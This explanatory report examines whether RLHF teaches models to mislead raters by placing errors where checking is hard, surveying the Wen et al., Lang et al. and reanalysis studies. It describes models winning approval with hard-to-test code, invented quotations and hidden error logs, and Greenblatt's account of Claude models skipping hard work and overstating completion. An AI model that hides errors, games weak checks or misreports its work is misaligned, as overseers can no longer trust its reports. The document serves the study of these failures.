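# Errors concentrated where raters cannot check, as evidence that a model was trained to mislead

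## Ratings, hidden errors and the proposed test

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models with rewards based on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. When a rater approves a wrong answer because they cannot detect the mistake, training reinforces that answer just as it would a right one. After enough rounds, most of a model's errors may be in places raters cannot check, such as code that is hard to read, citations nobody can look up, or one step of a long argument. This pattern might mean that the model learned through training to mislead its raters. It might also mean only that difficult tasks tend to be difficult to check, so errors would be concentrated there anyway.

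### How ratings become a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out the approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of short clips of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, asked which clip was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a three-stage training pipeline for language models. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses. The model then writes several responses to each prompt, people rank them, and developers train a separate *reward model* to predict which response people will prefer. In the last stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model, called the *policy*, so that its responses score higher with the reward model. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its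 starting point. Developers use a reward model because the algorithm needs a score for every response it tries, and people cannot supply that many. Some methods do without a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization adjusts the policy directly on people's comparisons. In both approaches, the optimization target comes from people's noisy judgments.

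A *rater* is a person or program whose approval serves as the training reward. In mathematics and coding, developers often use software that compares a final answer with a key or runs the model's code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this practice, cautions that such a verifier "is not an oracle" and can fail in its own ways.

### Correctness, approval and the training reward

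*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) separates three quantities that people loosely call "the reward". *Correctness* is what developers want, that the program works or the answer is true. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, which makes it too expensive to train on. *Human approval* is the verdict of a rater who has only a few minutes. The *training reward* is the automatic score that the algorithm increases. In the paper's programming task, a program earned the training reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because raters in a pilot study had checked programs by writing two or three simple tests each. The training reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63), while correctness correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

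If the training reward differs from human approval, the policy may learn to produce something that scores well but looks terrible, and a person will notice. Nobody in the loop notices when human approval differs from correctness. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early case, in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. To address this, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. People who evaluate text can be misled in similar ways. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who skimmed for keywords instead of checking, and who filled in the gaps in fluent answers themselves.

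*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stand-in reward *hackable* if there are two policies that it ranks in one order and the true reward ranks in the other. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point, but is rewarded only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. A rater who can see into only one room creates the same situation. Skalse and colleagues prove that almost any imperfect stand-in is hackable when every possible policy is considered. Hackability is therefore a poor guide to what a particular training run did, so a developer needs some evidence from the trained model itself.

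One such piece of evidence is the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that raters approve. If raters accept 30 of 100 wrong programs, the rate is 30%. Wen and colleagues compute it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the model fails cannot affect the rate. They report that the rate rose in a programming experiment and a reading experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll suspect that cut-off inputs in the training set-up caused much of the effect.

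### Parts, verifiability and skew

The false positive rate concerns whole outputs. The test at issue looks inside them, at *parts*. A part is the unit in which one counts errors: a claim, a citation, a function in a program, a step in a proof. Each part has a *verifiability*, which is the chance that a rater with stated time and tools would catch an error in it if one were there:

*v* = P(rater flags the part | the part contains an error)

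Without the condition after the bar, a rater could score well without catching any errors. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that if a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a rater who accepts every answer is right 90% of the time. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos, the experimenters planted errors in the system's output and asked experts to review it. The experts caught 44% of the errors, so the average verifiability for those experts was 0.44. They also objected to 10% of the correct outputs. This second figure matters because a rater who objected to everything would catch every error without verifying anything.

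Some claims in a single output are easier to check than others. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers 20 seconds per item, and they offer two examples from descriptions of photographs. Anyone can see that a cloudy sky is not "clear and cloudless", but it is much harder to tell from a picture whether a boat is wooden. The claim about the boat would also be easy to check with a day to spend and the boatyard's records, so the definition of verifiability has to specify the time and tools available.

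A *hidden error* is an error in a part that is hard to verify. The term does not imply that anyone hid the error.

Unreadable code is one source of hidden errors. Wen and colleagues print two wrong programs for the same problem. The model before RLHF put its logic in a small helper function, where raters could easily find the fault. The model after RLHF wrote nested loops and conditions with no helper function. Raters fell back on writing tests, and because every test passed, they wrongly believed the program was correct.

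An unverifiable citation works differently, because the text is readable. In the same paper's reading task, the trained model defended a wrong answer with quotations containing statistics it had made up about the economic gains from open-access publishing. Raters had three minutes to search a passage, typically of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and this one commented that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

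Errors can also be buried in the middle of long reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) traces most of the errors in the cases it examined by hand to wrong reasoning steps, and suggests that this happens because the reward depends only on the final answer. A model then loses no reward for a wrong step as long as its final answer matches the answer key.

Every model makes some hidden errors, so a count of them alone is weak evidence that a model was trained to mislead. The test needs a *reference model* for comparison, either the same model before training on ratings or a *truth-trained model*, one rewarded for being correct instead of for winning approval. (Textbooks also use "reference model" for the model that the drift penalty keeps the policy close to, often the model before training.) The choice can change the result. Pang and colleagues trained a model on correctness alone,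 and their ten participants then caught 60% of the errors in its image descriptions, against 70% for the model before training. Compared with the model before training, the trained model appears to have learned to hide errors from people, although its reward did not depend on any rater's approval. The study was small, with ten people judging 100 sentences per model, but it is enough to make comparing only with an untrained model look risky.

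*Skew* is how much more a trained model's errors are concentrated in parts of low verifiability than the reference model's errors are. The simplest measure is the share of the trained model's errors that are hidden minus the same share for the reference model.

### The test on 400 parts

Suppose a model's outputs contain 400 parts, and raters can in practice check only 200 of them. Experts with unlimited time then check all 400 and count the errors.

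| | Reference model | After training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 200 checkable parts | 40 | 10 |
| Errors in the 200 uncheckable parts | 40 | 40 |
| All errors | 80 | 50 |
| Hidden share of errors | 50% | 80% |

The skew is 30 percentage points. Someone applying the test would reason as follows. The reference model failed on one part in five in both groups, so the uncheckable parts were no harder for it than the checkable ones. Training then cut errors in the checkable group to a quarter and left the uncheckable group unchanged. Since the groups differ in whether a rater can see a mistake, the training reward must have depended on raters' approval rather than correctness, and the trained model collects reward for 40 errors that its raters take for good work. The strongest version of the inference is that training has taught the model to mislead.

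The same figures show why skew should not be confused with the false positive rate. Suppose each part counts as a separate output, and raters catch 90% of errors in checkable parts and 10% in uncheckable ones. They miss 4 + 36 = 40 of the reference model's 80 errors (50%) and 1 + 36 = 37 of the trained model's 50 (74%). The false positive rate rises although no error became harder to spot. The rise disappears if we count as Wen and colleagues do. If the trained model's 50 errors all fall in parts that the reference model also got wrong, raters miss 37 of those 50 for either model. Their measure responds when wrong outputs become more convincing, whereas skew depends on where the errors are and can rise even if none has become more convincing.

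There are three ways to read the numbers in the table. On the *exploitation* reading, the policy gains reward from the raters' mistakes instead of from better work. This may include *placement*, where training makes hidden errors more common, or errors harder to find, because that wins approval. On the *difficulty* reading, parts that are hard to check also tend to be hard to get right, and an improving model fixes the easy parts first whatever its reward, so a truth-trained model would also end up somewhere near 10 and 40. On the third reading, ratings shaped the pattern without training the model to mislead. Training either eliminates the errors that raters catch and leaves the rest as they were (*removal*), or shifts effort toward the checked parts so that the unchecked ones get worse (*neglect*).

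### Why the reading matters

If skew reliably indicates exploitation, a developer can detect misleading behaviour from outputs alone, without establishing what the model intends. Few other methods are available. Developers usually read a handful of samples, but the errors can get past them too, as Wen and colleagues say of themselves. They also tried a probe, a small classifier that works on a model's internal activations. An earlier probe of this kind had identified a deliberately sabotaged model's flawed programs almost perfectly, but the method did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model. One possible reason is that a policy that has drifted into writing convincing wrong programs may not represent them internally as wrong, which would leave the probe nothing to detect.

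Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, define misleading behaviour without reference to motive. Their toy agent installs software and can discard error messages so that they don't appear in the log. A rater who thinks concealment unlikely prefers a log with no errors to one that reports a failure, so training favours concealment. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy when, on average, raters overestimate its results more than the reference policy's and its results also look better to them. Lang and colleagues use as their reference the truly best policy, which one can work out for a toy installer but not for a language model.

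Skew, like deceptive inflation, compares the trained model with a reference, but it does not require the raters' overestimate to have grown. In the 400-part example, raters missed 40 errors before training and 37 after. With the untrained model as the reference, their overestimate shrank, so there is no deceptive inflation, yet the skew is 30 points. A developer who took that skew as proof that the model was trained to mislead would discard a training run that had cut the errors from 80 to 50.

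## The view that the pattern shows training against the raters

A policy can win approval by doing better work or by making its faults harder to notice. Hiding faults works only where raters check badly, and there it is often easier than fixing them. People who read skew as exploitation think that training tends to settle on whatever is easier. On their account, the 40 errors in the uncheckable parts of the 400-part example survive because they did not reduce the model's reward.

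Errors concentrated where raters cannot check are not enough to show that a model was trained to mislead them, because the same pattern would appear if those questions were simply harder. The case depends on evidence that hard questions would not produce by themselves. For example, raters might get worse at judging answers to the same questions, wrong outputs might change in form so that the usual checks stop catching them, or a model might leave its failures out of its report even though reporting them is easy.

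### The human study

In most earlier experiments on misleading models, researchers produced the behaviour on purpose by telling a model to deceive, training it on malicious examples, or giving it a reward designed to be easy to cheat. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) asked whether ordinary RLHF would make models misleading when nobody intended it.

The study used two tasks with known correct answers. The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each question's options were cut to the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and write an argument for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

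Both models had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which was small even then. Each was first trained to imitate example answers or programs and then went through reinforcement learning. For the programming reward, the two simplest tests were the ones that the most programs from the initial model could pass. The reading task had two training runs with different reward models. One reward model was trained to predict people's verdicts on arguments about such questions (the task-specific reward). The other was trained on data from ChatbotArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers (the general reward).

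Wen and colleagues then paid people to judge the results. They started with 45 raters for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and after a practice round they dropped those who approved blindly or tested carelessly. That left 35 raters for the reading task, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 engineering and computer science students for the programming task. Raters had three minutes for each reading answer and ten minutes for each program, and the programmers could run the code on their own inputs. The raters judged both models' outputs on 250 questions per dataset without knowing which model had written which, and nobody saw the same question twice. A correct verdict on a reading answer earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, and a programmer who was both certain and right earned $9.

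| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three runs, but a developer who tracked approval would have thought the models were improving. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, which is worse than chance.

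The argument rests mostly on the bottom row, because it covers only the questions that both models got wrong. Wen and colleagues drew 200 of the 250 questions from those that both models got right or both got wrong, balanced between the two kinds, so each false positive rate rests on roughly 100 questions. The smallest rise is 18 points, while a gap of a few points could be luck in a sample that small.

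Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible raters drove the result and whether raters got tired of the trained model's outputs. The error rate rose for 71% of the reading raters under the task-specific reward, for 76% under the general reward, and for 90% of the programmers. The rise was statistically significant in all three runs, though only just in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten raters. Raters did not put in less effort either. Reading raters used the full three minutes for both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones.

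Raters also became more confident in their mistakes. In the reading task, more of them marked a wrong answer as correct with 100% confidence. In the programming task, raters mostly went no higher than 75%. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because people who know the problems are hard hesitate to call any program free of bugs.

### Where the errors went

These rates show that wrong outputs became more convincing, but not how. To find out how, Wen and colleagues examined the reasons raters gave and compared the outputs side by side.

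In the reading task, the initial model often made mistakes that the rater could see. One of its arguments began by defending answer A and ended by supporting answer B, and the rater noticed. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers supported the same answer throughout. Both models made up evidence, but the initial model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Real quotations could mislead too. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a story, were robots or an alien race. Both models wrongly chose the alien race and quoted lines from the passage. The rater pointed out that the initial model's quotation did not rule out robots, but accepted the trained model's selection as "the evidence needed". Checking that the quoted lines were in the story would not have exposed the error, because they were there, and the rater would have had to find the lines that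 the model left out.

The programming task shows more clearly where errors ended up, because Wen and colleagues could describe the raters' habits. In the pilot study, raters avoided testing complicated inputs such as large numbers. They could easily catch a fault that appears on a small input, but one that appears only on large or unusual inputs would be very hard for them to detect.

Raters also tended to look first for mistakes with *edge cases*, the unusual inputs at the limits of what a program must handle. In one problem, a cinema clerk who starts with no money sells 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people with notes of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the program has to decide whether everyone can get their change. The initial model's program looked back at the notes of the previous two customers without checking that there had been two previous customers, and raters easily spotted the fault.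 The trained model's program made that check but was still wrong. Raters found nothing suspicious in it, and it passed all five tests they wrote.

A fix like this is a limited improvement, so it is not strong evidence of exploitation. The changes in structure are harder to explain on the other readings. Wen and colleagues compared the wrong programs from each model and found that the number of *helper functions*, short named pieces of code that each do one job, went down, while *cyclomatic complexity*, a standard measure of how much a program branches, went up. A program that runs straight through from top to bottom has a complexity of 1, and each loop or if-statement adds 1, so a loop with two if-statements inside it scores 4. The number is roughly how many routes a reader must follow, or a tester must try, to cover the program. Someone who writes two or three tests can cover a program of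 complexity 3 fairly well but will miss most of one with complexity 12.

Of the two wrong programs described in the previous section, the trained model's passed every test that raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests in APPS. The initial model's passed 58.3% of the full set.

Raters wrote small, simple tests, the same kind that made up the training reward, and the trained model's program worked on those inputs. It failed nearly three-quarters of the full tests, on inputs that no rater tried in ten minutes. If a rater had instead picked three tests at random from the full set, a rough calculation suggests that the trained model's program would have passed all three about 2% of the time (0.268 × 0.268 × 0.268), and the initial model's program about 20% of the time.

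Wen and colleagues' table includes the pair above and three more in which raters recognized that the initial model's program was wrong, then approved the trained model's wrong program after testing it.

| Full tests passed before training | Full tests passed after training | How raters caught the earlier program | Raters' tests of the later program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.3% | 26.8% | Found the fault in a helper function | All passed |
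| 58.1% | 32.6% | Saw that the code ignored one condition | All three passed |
| 34.2% | 44.7% | First test failed | All three passed |
| 0% | 26.8% | First test failed | All four passed |

The two lower rows have an innocent explanation. The later program handled more inputs correctly, and errors in a nearly correct program are harder to catch than errors in one that fails badly. The two upper rows have no such explanation, because the program got worse while raters' opinion of it improved. Wen and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations, so the table cannot show which kind is more common.

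Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned "to predict and hack" the tests that people write, since the raters' tests played no part in training. A simpler explanation also fits. Training rewarded programs for handling simple inputs, and raters tried simple inputs, so a program that handled only those earned reward and passed the raters' tests. This still counts as exploitation in the sense used here, because the policy's extra approval came from a gap in the raters' checking while correctness hardly changed.

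The drop in code readability is weaker evidence for the exploitation reading than it first seems. The reward in the programming task came from running two tests. No person or reward model looked at the code during training, so a confusing program earned no more than a clear one. Training did make the code harder to read, which made errors harder to find, but this must have been a by-product of something other than winning approval, perhaps of patching a program until particular small inputs came out right. In the reading task, a reward model did score the wording of the arguments, so persuasive prose could earn reward directly. However, the reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts weakens the evidence for this view most in that task.

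Wen and colleagues ran a control in which they rewarded correctness itself, and the false positive rate rose much less. This is the experiment's best evidence against the objection that any training would have had the same effect. But the study covers two kinds of task, and all the raters for each task had similar skills. Wen and colleagues say that stronger or weaker raters might have given different results.

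### Why training on approval favours a good appearance

Lang and colleagues give a general argument for expecting results like these when an agent's raters see only part of what happens, as with the software installer in the previous section.

Everything the agent does in one attempt, taken together, has a *true value*. The rater sees only the log, so they estimate that value by averaging over what the agent might have done to produce the log, weighted by how likely each possibility seems. This average is the *apparent value*. Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything. With enough comparisons, it learns the apparent value but treats it as the true one, then looks for the policy with the highest apparent value.

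Write *T* for a policy's average true value and *A* for its average apparent value. Raters overestimate some attempts and underestimate others. Let *O* be the average overestimate, counting zero for any attempt that raters do not overestimate, and let *U* be the average underestimate, counted the same way. Then

*A* − *T* = *O* − *U*

If the truly best policy and the best-looking policy are different and not tied, the best-looking one has a higher *A* and a lower *T*. This makes the left side of the equation larger, so the right side must be larger too, which requires a higher *O*, a lower *U*, or both.

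Lang and colleagues call the two possibilities *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. A policy shows deceptive inflation, discussed in the previous section, if both *O* and *A* are higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if both *U* and *T* are lower. Raters then underestimate the policy less, but the changes that achieve this also lower its true value. They prove that when the same events always produce the same log, the policy that looks best to raters must show at least one of these relative to the truly best policy.

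In the example, the agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and appears in the log. Failure subtracts 5 points, or 6 if the agent suppressed the error message, because people dislike concealment in itself. Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log shows only the driver, either the agent stopped there (1 point in total) or it tried, failed and hid the failure (−5 in total). A rater who finds these equally likely gives this log −2, which is higher than the −4 for a log that reports the failure.

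| After installing the driver, the agent | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The honest attempt is the best policy, but hiding errors looks best to raters, so RLHF selects hiding. Raters overestimate the hiding policy by 1.5 points on average and do not overestimate the honest one, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation. This can happen even when the rater is suspicious, because with these numbers honest logging wins only if the rater is more than about 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues trained agents with simulated raters over a range of suspicion levels and penalties, and the agents switched from hiding to logging where the theory predicted.

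Very suspicious raters create the opposite problem, overjustification. Suppose that the installation works only one time in ten and that the rater is 90% sure a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after the driver and keep its 1 point. But the rater would give the silent log −4.4, while an attempt with full logging averages −2.5, even though it usually fails, so training selects the attempt. The agent wastes effort on an installation that will probably fail because the full log lets it show the rater that it is hiding nothing.

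In a variant of the example, the agent can install Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work, and a successful NumPy installation leaves no message. When the rater was 90% confident that silence meant success, the agent learned to stop after Python, and the rater overestimated its results by 4.5 of the 5 points that a NumPy installation was worth. The agent skipped a step that the rater could not see was missing, rather than hiding an error.

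The theorem describes the best policies that unlimited training could reach, so it identifies an incentive but does not predict what a given training run will produce. It also depends on raters not knowing how the policy behaves. Lang and colleagues show that if a rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the apparent value would equal the true value on average, even if the rater saw nothing, because the rater would already have accounted for the concealment. Real raters know much less, although they may learn to distrust a model that has misled them before.

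In a post explaining the paper, Lang and colleagues say that their model covers only missing information, not a shortage of time or expertise. The model still fits Wen and colleagues' programming task reasonably well. The raters had the whole program on the screen, but they did not see how it behaved on inputs they did not try, and ten minutes allowed for only a few inputs. The model fits less well when an argument contains a subtle fallacy, because everything the rater needs is on the page.

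The same post connects overestimation to false positives. If outputs are simply right or wrong and raters always give a firm verdict, *O* is the share of all outputs that are wrong and approved, while the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that are approved. A model that gets many more answers right can therefore mislead people less often overall even as its remaining errors become more convincing. Anyone using Lang and colleagues' definitions as a test has to decide which of the two measures matters.

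### Overselling and skipped work in 2026

Wen and colleagues' models were very small by 2026 standards, and Lang and colleagues' agents had only four actions to choose from. The evidence from recent commercial models is less controlled. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks, often without supervision. He reports that the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He saw this mostly on tasks that were larger or harder, outside ordinary software engineering, or difficult to check with a program.

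In one case, Opus 4.5 was asked to convert a codebase to *asynchronous* code, which lets a program do other things while it waits for a slow operation. It wrote a plan and added asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model's summary described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old functions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the model said it had not.

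According to Greenblatt, the skipped parts were typically the harder ones, where the model was more likely to fail and where no simple automatic check would reveal the omission. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published result on language models and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. Another time, a model ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors.

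Greenblatt tentatively guesses that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning it. This explanation is close to Lang and colleagues' NumPy example. A grader who notices a failed attempt lowers the model's reward, but may not lower it for a part missing from a long and confident report.

These observations have a serious weakness as evidence about skew. The tasks where Greenblatt saw the most trouble were both hard to do and hard to check, and he did not compare the models with versions trained in some other way. He says that for many of his examples it is unclear whether the fault lies in the model's alignment or its ability, and that his way of using the models probably makes these problems more common and more visible than they are for most people. Some of the early stopping may have happened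 because training penalized attempts that ran too long, since Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of *context*, the limited amount of text that a model can work with at once. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete, which he attributes mostly to its larger context.

The omissions from the reports are harder to explain by the difficulty of the tasks. Converting a large codebase is hard, but writing "I did not convert the code that the program uses" is easy, and the model could say so as soon as someone asked. The same thing happened when Greenblatt had a model build a dataset whose questions accidentally contained part of the information that they were supposed to test for. When the model was asked to show some of the data, it displayed a neat sample and mentioned no problem. When it was asked if there were any issues, it identified this one at once. The second question may have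 prompted the model to look again, so this does not prove that it knew about the flaw when it wrote the first reply. But difficulty alone is a poor explanation for a model's failure to mention problems that it can find on request.

Reviews by other AI models helped only partly. Redwood Research's essay describes write-ups that persuaded a second model that the work had succeeded when it had not, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that kind of cheating. Reviewers' scores could also be a poor measure of real progress, partly because the attempts that cheated achieved less but looked better. If developers use such reviewers to produce training rewards, the reviewers become raters in the sense used here, and a model can learn to exploit them as it can learn to exploit people.

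Greenblatt is fairly optimistic about the specific failures he saw. He gives about a 70% chance that, within a year of writing, they will have become much rarer or at least stopped being one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they will be almost completely gone. Both figures are for tasks that are as demanding for the models of that time, and as hard to check, as his own tasks were in April 2026. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist in work where experts often disagree, no program can check the result, and judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

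He calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it to a jumble of habits that did well in training, together with something like motivated reasoning. He does not believe that the models are pursuing a hidden plan, and he had not seen Anthropic's models lie directly and with obvious intent. Deceptive inflation does not require intent either. The claim that a model exploits its raters, in this sense, is about what training rewarded, and it would still hold if the model did not know it was misleading anyone.

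## The view that hard work is simply hard to check

Greenblatt saw the most trouble on tasks that were both hard to do and hard to check, and these two properties usually go together. A long proof has more steps to get wrong and to check. A birthday that appears in only one obituary is hard for a model to learn and for a rater to look up.

On this view, difficulty alone can explain why errors concentrate where raters cannot check. Difficulty is a *confound* because it both causes errors and makes work harder to check, so errors would gather in the hard-to-check parts even if raters' approval had never affected the model. People who hold this view can accept that raters miss errors and that training rewards the missed ones, but they deny that anyone can infer from where the errors fall that the model is exploiting raters.

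### Skew in a model trained on correct answers

The difficulty reading still has to explain why hidden errors make up a growing share of all errors during training.

Suppose a model's outputs contain 100 parts that are easy to do and easy to check, and 100 that are hard to do and hard to check. Developers train the model on an answer key that is always right, and no rater sees its work.

| | Before training | After training on correct answers |
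|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 100 easy parts | 30 | 5 |
| Errors in the 100 hard parts | 60 | 50 |
| All errors | 90 | 55 |
| Hidden share of errors | 67% | 91% |

The hidden share rises by 24 points, close to the 30 points in the 400-part example, even though there was nobody to mislead. The share depends only on the ratio of hard errors to easy ones, which went from 2 to 10. It rises whenever training cuts easy errors by a larger proportion than hard ones (here 83% against 17%). If training had halved both, the share would have stayed at 67%. The difficulty reading therefore assumes only that training fixes easy errors faster.

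The result also depends on when the errors are measured. If training continues with the same reward until the hard errors fall to 20 while the easy ones stay at 5, the hidden share drops to 80% and the skew to 13 points. Comparing with a truth-trained model avoids this problem if that model has had a comparable amount of training, because it then also ends near 5 and 50, but comparing with an untrained model does not. In Pang and colleagues' work on image descriptions, people caught a smaller share of the errors after training on correctness alone, which suggests that the danger is real.

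This objection applies to the 400-part example even though its reference model failed on one part in five in both groups, because equally common errors may not be equally easy to fix. The 40 errors in the checkable group might be slips that practice removes, while the 40 in the other group might come from facts missing from the training data. A model trained on a perfect answer key would then also finish with about 10 and 40 errors. An experiment that holds difficulty equal therefore has to match parts on how readily training fixes the errors, as well as on how often the model fails at the start.

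### The reanalysis of the reading experiment

Difficulty did not seem able to explain Wen and colleagues' results, because raters accepted more wrong answers after training even on questions the model had failed all along. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, whose reanalysis appeared in ICLR Blogposts, had meant to build on the study by replacing the human raters with AI. They started by rerunning the published code for the reading task with the general reward model. At first they got the same result as the original simulation, in which reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly.

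Then they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter in about 98% of answers, whatever the question. The letter was A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time, before any reinforcement learning.

The likely cause was that the code cut every story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Wen and colleagues had to shorten some stories because Llama 2, the model they trained, accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but that limit is about 8.5 times as high as the one they used. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. It judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the shortened validation stories did not. GPT-4o was a fair judge, since it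 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the full story.

These figures roughly limit the accuracy that honest training could achieve. If a model can work out 12% of two-option questions from the text and has to guess the rest, its accuracy cannot go much above 56% (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5). Wen and colleagues' model started at about 52% and finished at about 50%.

The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story. It could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so it could reward little except how convincing the argument sounded.

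Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. To do so, they switched to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that can handle long texts. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the prompts to resemble those of an earlier experiment on AI debate. Reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but again left out part of the story.

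| Run | What the policy saw | What the reward model saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | First 482 tokens | No story | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly |
| New model and prompts | Shortened story | No story | Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as reward rose |
| New model and prompts | Full story | Full story | Both rose, accuracy reached 72% |

In the middle row, accuracy no longer fell even though the text was still missing, so the older model or the older prompts must have contributed to the original result. This contradicts Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's statement at one point that the missing text was entirely responsible. The researchers did not test the model and prompts separately, partly because each run with long stories took eight high-end graphics processors for about three days. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls while reward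 rises. This excludes a policy whose accuracy stays flat while its arguments become more persuasive, even though it would mislead people in just the way that Wen and colleagues describe.

The new prompts also told the reward model that an automatic checker had marked which quotations really came from the story, information the original raters lacked. Some of the improvement may be due to this, since inventing quotations was one of the trained model's main ways of defending a wrong answer.

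Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the original human study, so nobody knows whether people would find the repaired model's remaining errors more convincing than before. They also did not rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward, though they see no reason why it would not have the same problem, because that reward model also learned to judge arguments without the story.

On the programming task, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll only inspected the set-up and tested the starting model, which scored about 35%, as it had in the original. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit and lost their endings, and the policy's replies were also limited to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the limit on replies encouraged dense code. If so, it would explain, without involving raters, why helper functions disappeared, a change that the reward in that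 task could not have favoured directly. Even so, in the version they posted on 1 December 2025, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the programming result. The reanalysis does not explain the programs that passed fewer of the full tests after training yet convinced raters who had rejected the earlier version.

They also call it "clearly true" that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed products, where the feedback came from users rather than paid annotators. They object that the study reveals little about how often ordinary training leads a model to act on that incentive.

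### The reply from Wen and colleagues

In the December 2025 version, Wen and colleagues reply that their study is a *model organism*, a simplified system built to study a behaviour, and that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They did not intend the policy to mislead people, and they did not prompt it to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. In their view, a training run does not count as deliberately eliciting bad behaviour just because a model can cheat the reward, since models can cheat almost any reward learned from human preferences. They concede that intentionality is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

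They say their setup is realistic because popular training software commonly cuts inputs short and many companies cannot afford the long inputs that the leading laboratories use. They kept the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Earlier debate experiments on the same dataset had also given judges less information than the debaters.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object that the paper mentions neither choice. They also point out that the judges in the debate experiment had help, including a tool that confirmed quotations.

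The reply justifies the reward model's set-up better than the policy's. Hurried raters do judge many claims without seeing the source, so a reward model that sees none of the story is an extreme version of a real situation. But raters' lack of time is no reason to hide nine-tenths of the story from the model that has to answer the question. Companies with small budgets may well do this by accident, though it is still hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the set-up as "standard, innocuous practices".

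### What a model without the story can get wrong

The missing text matters for skew because the reward model and the policy both lack it. Some faults in an argument are visible without the story, such as opening in favour of A and closing in favour of B, so the reward model can penalize them and the policy can fix them. But the reward model cannot detect a false claim about the end of the story, and the policy cannot correct it, because neither has the ending.

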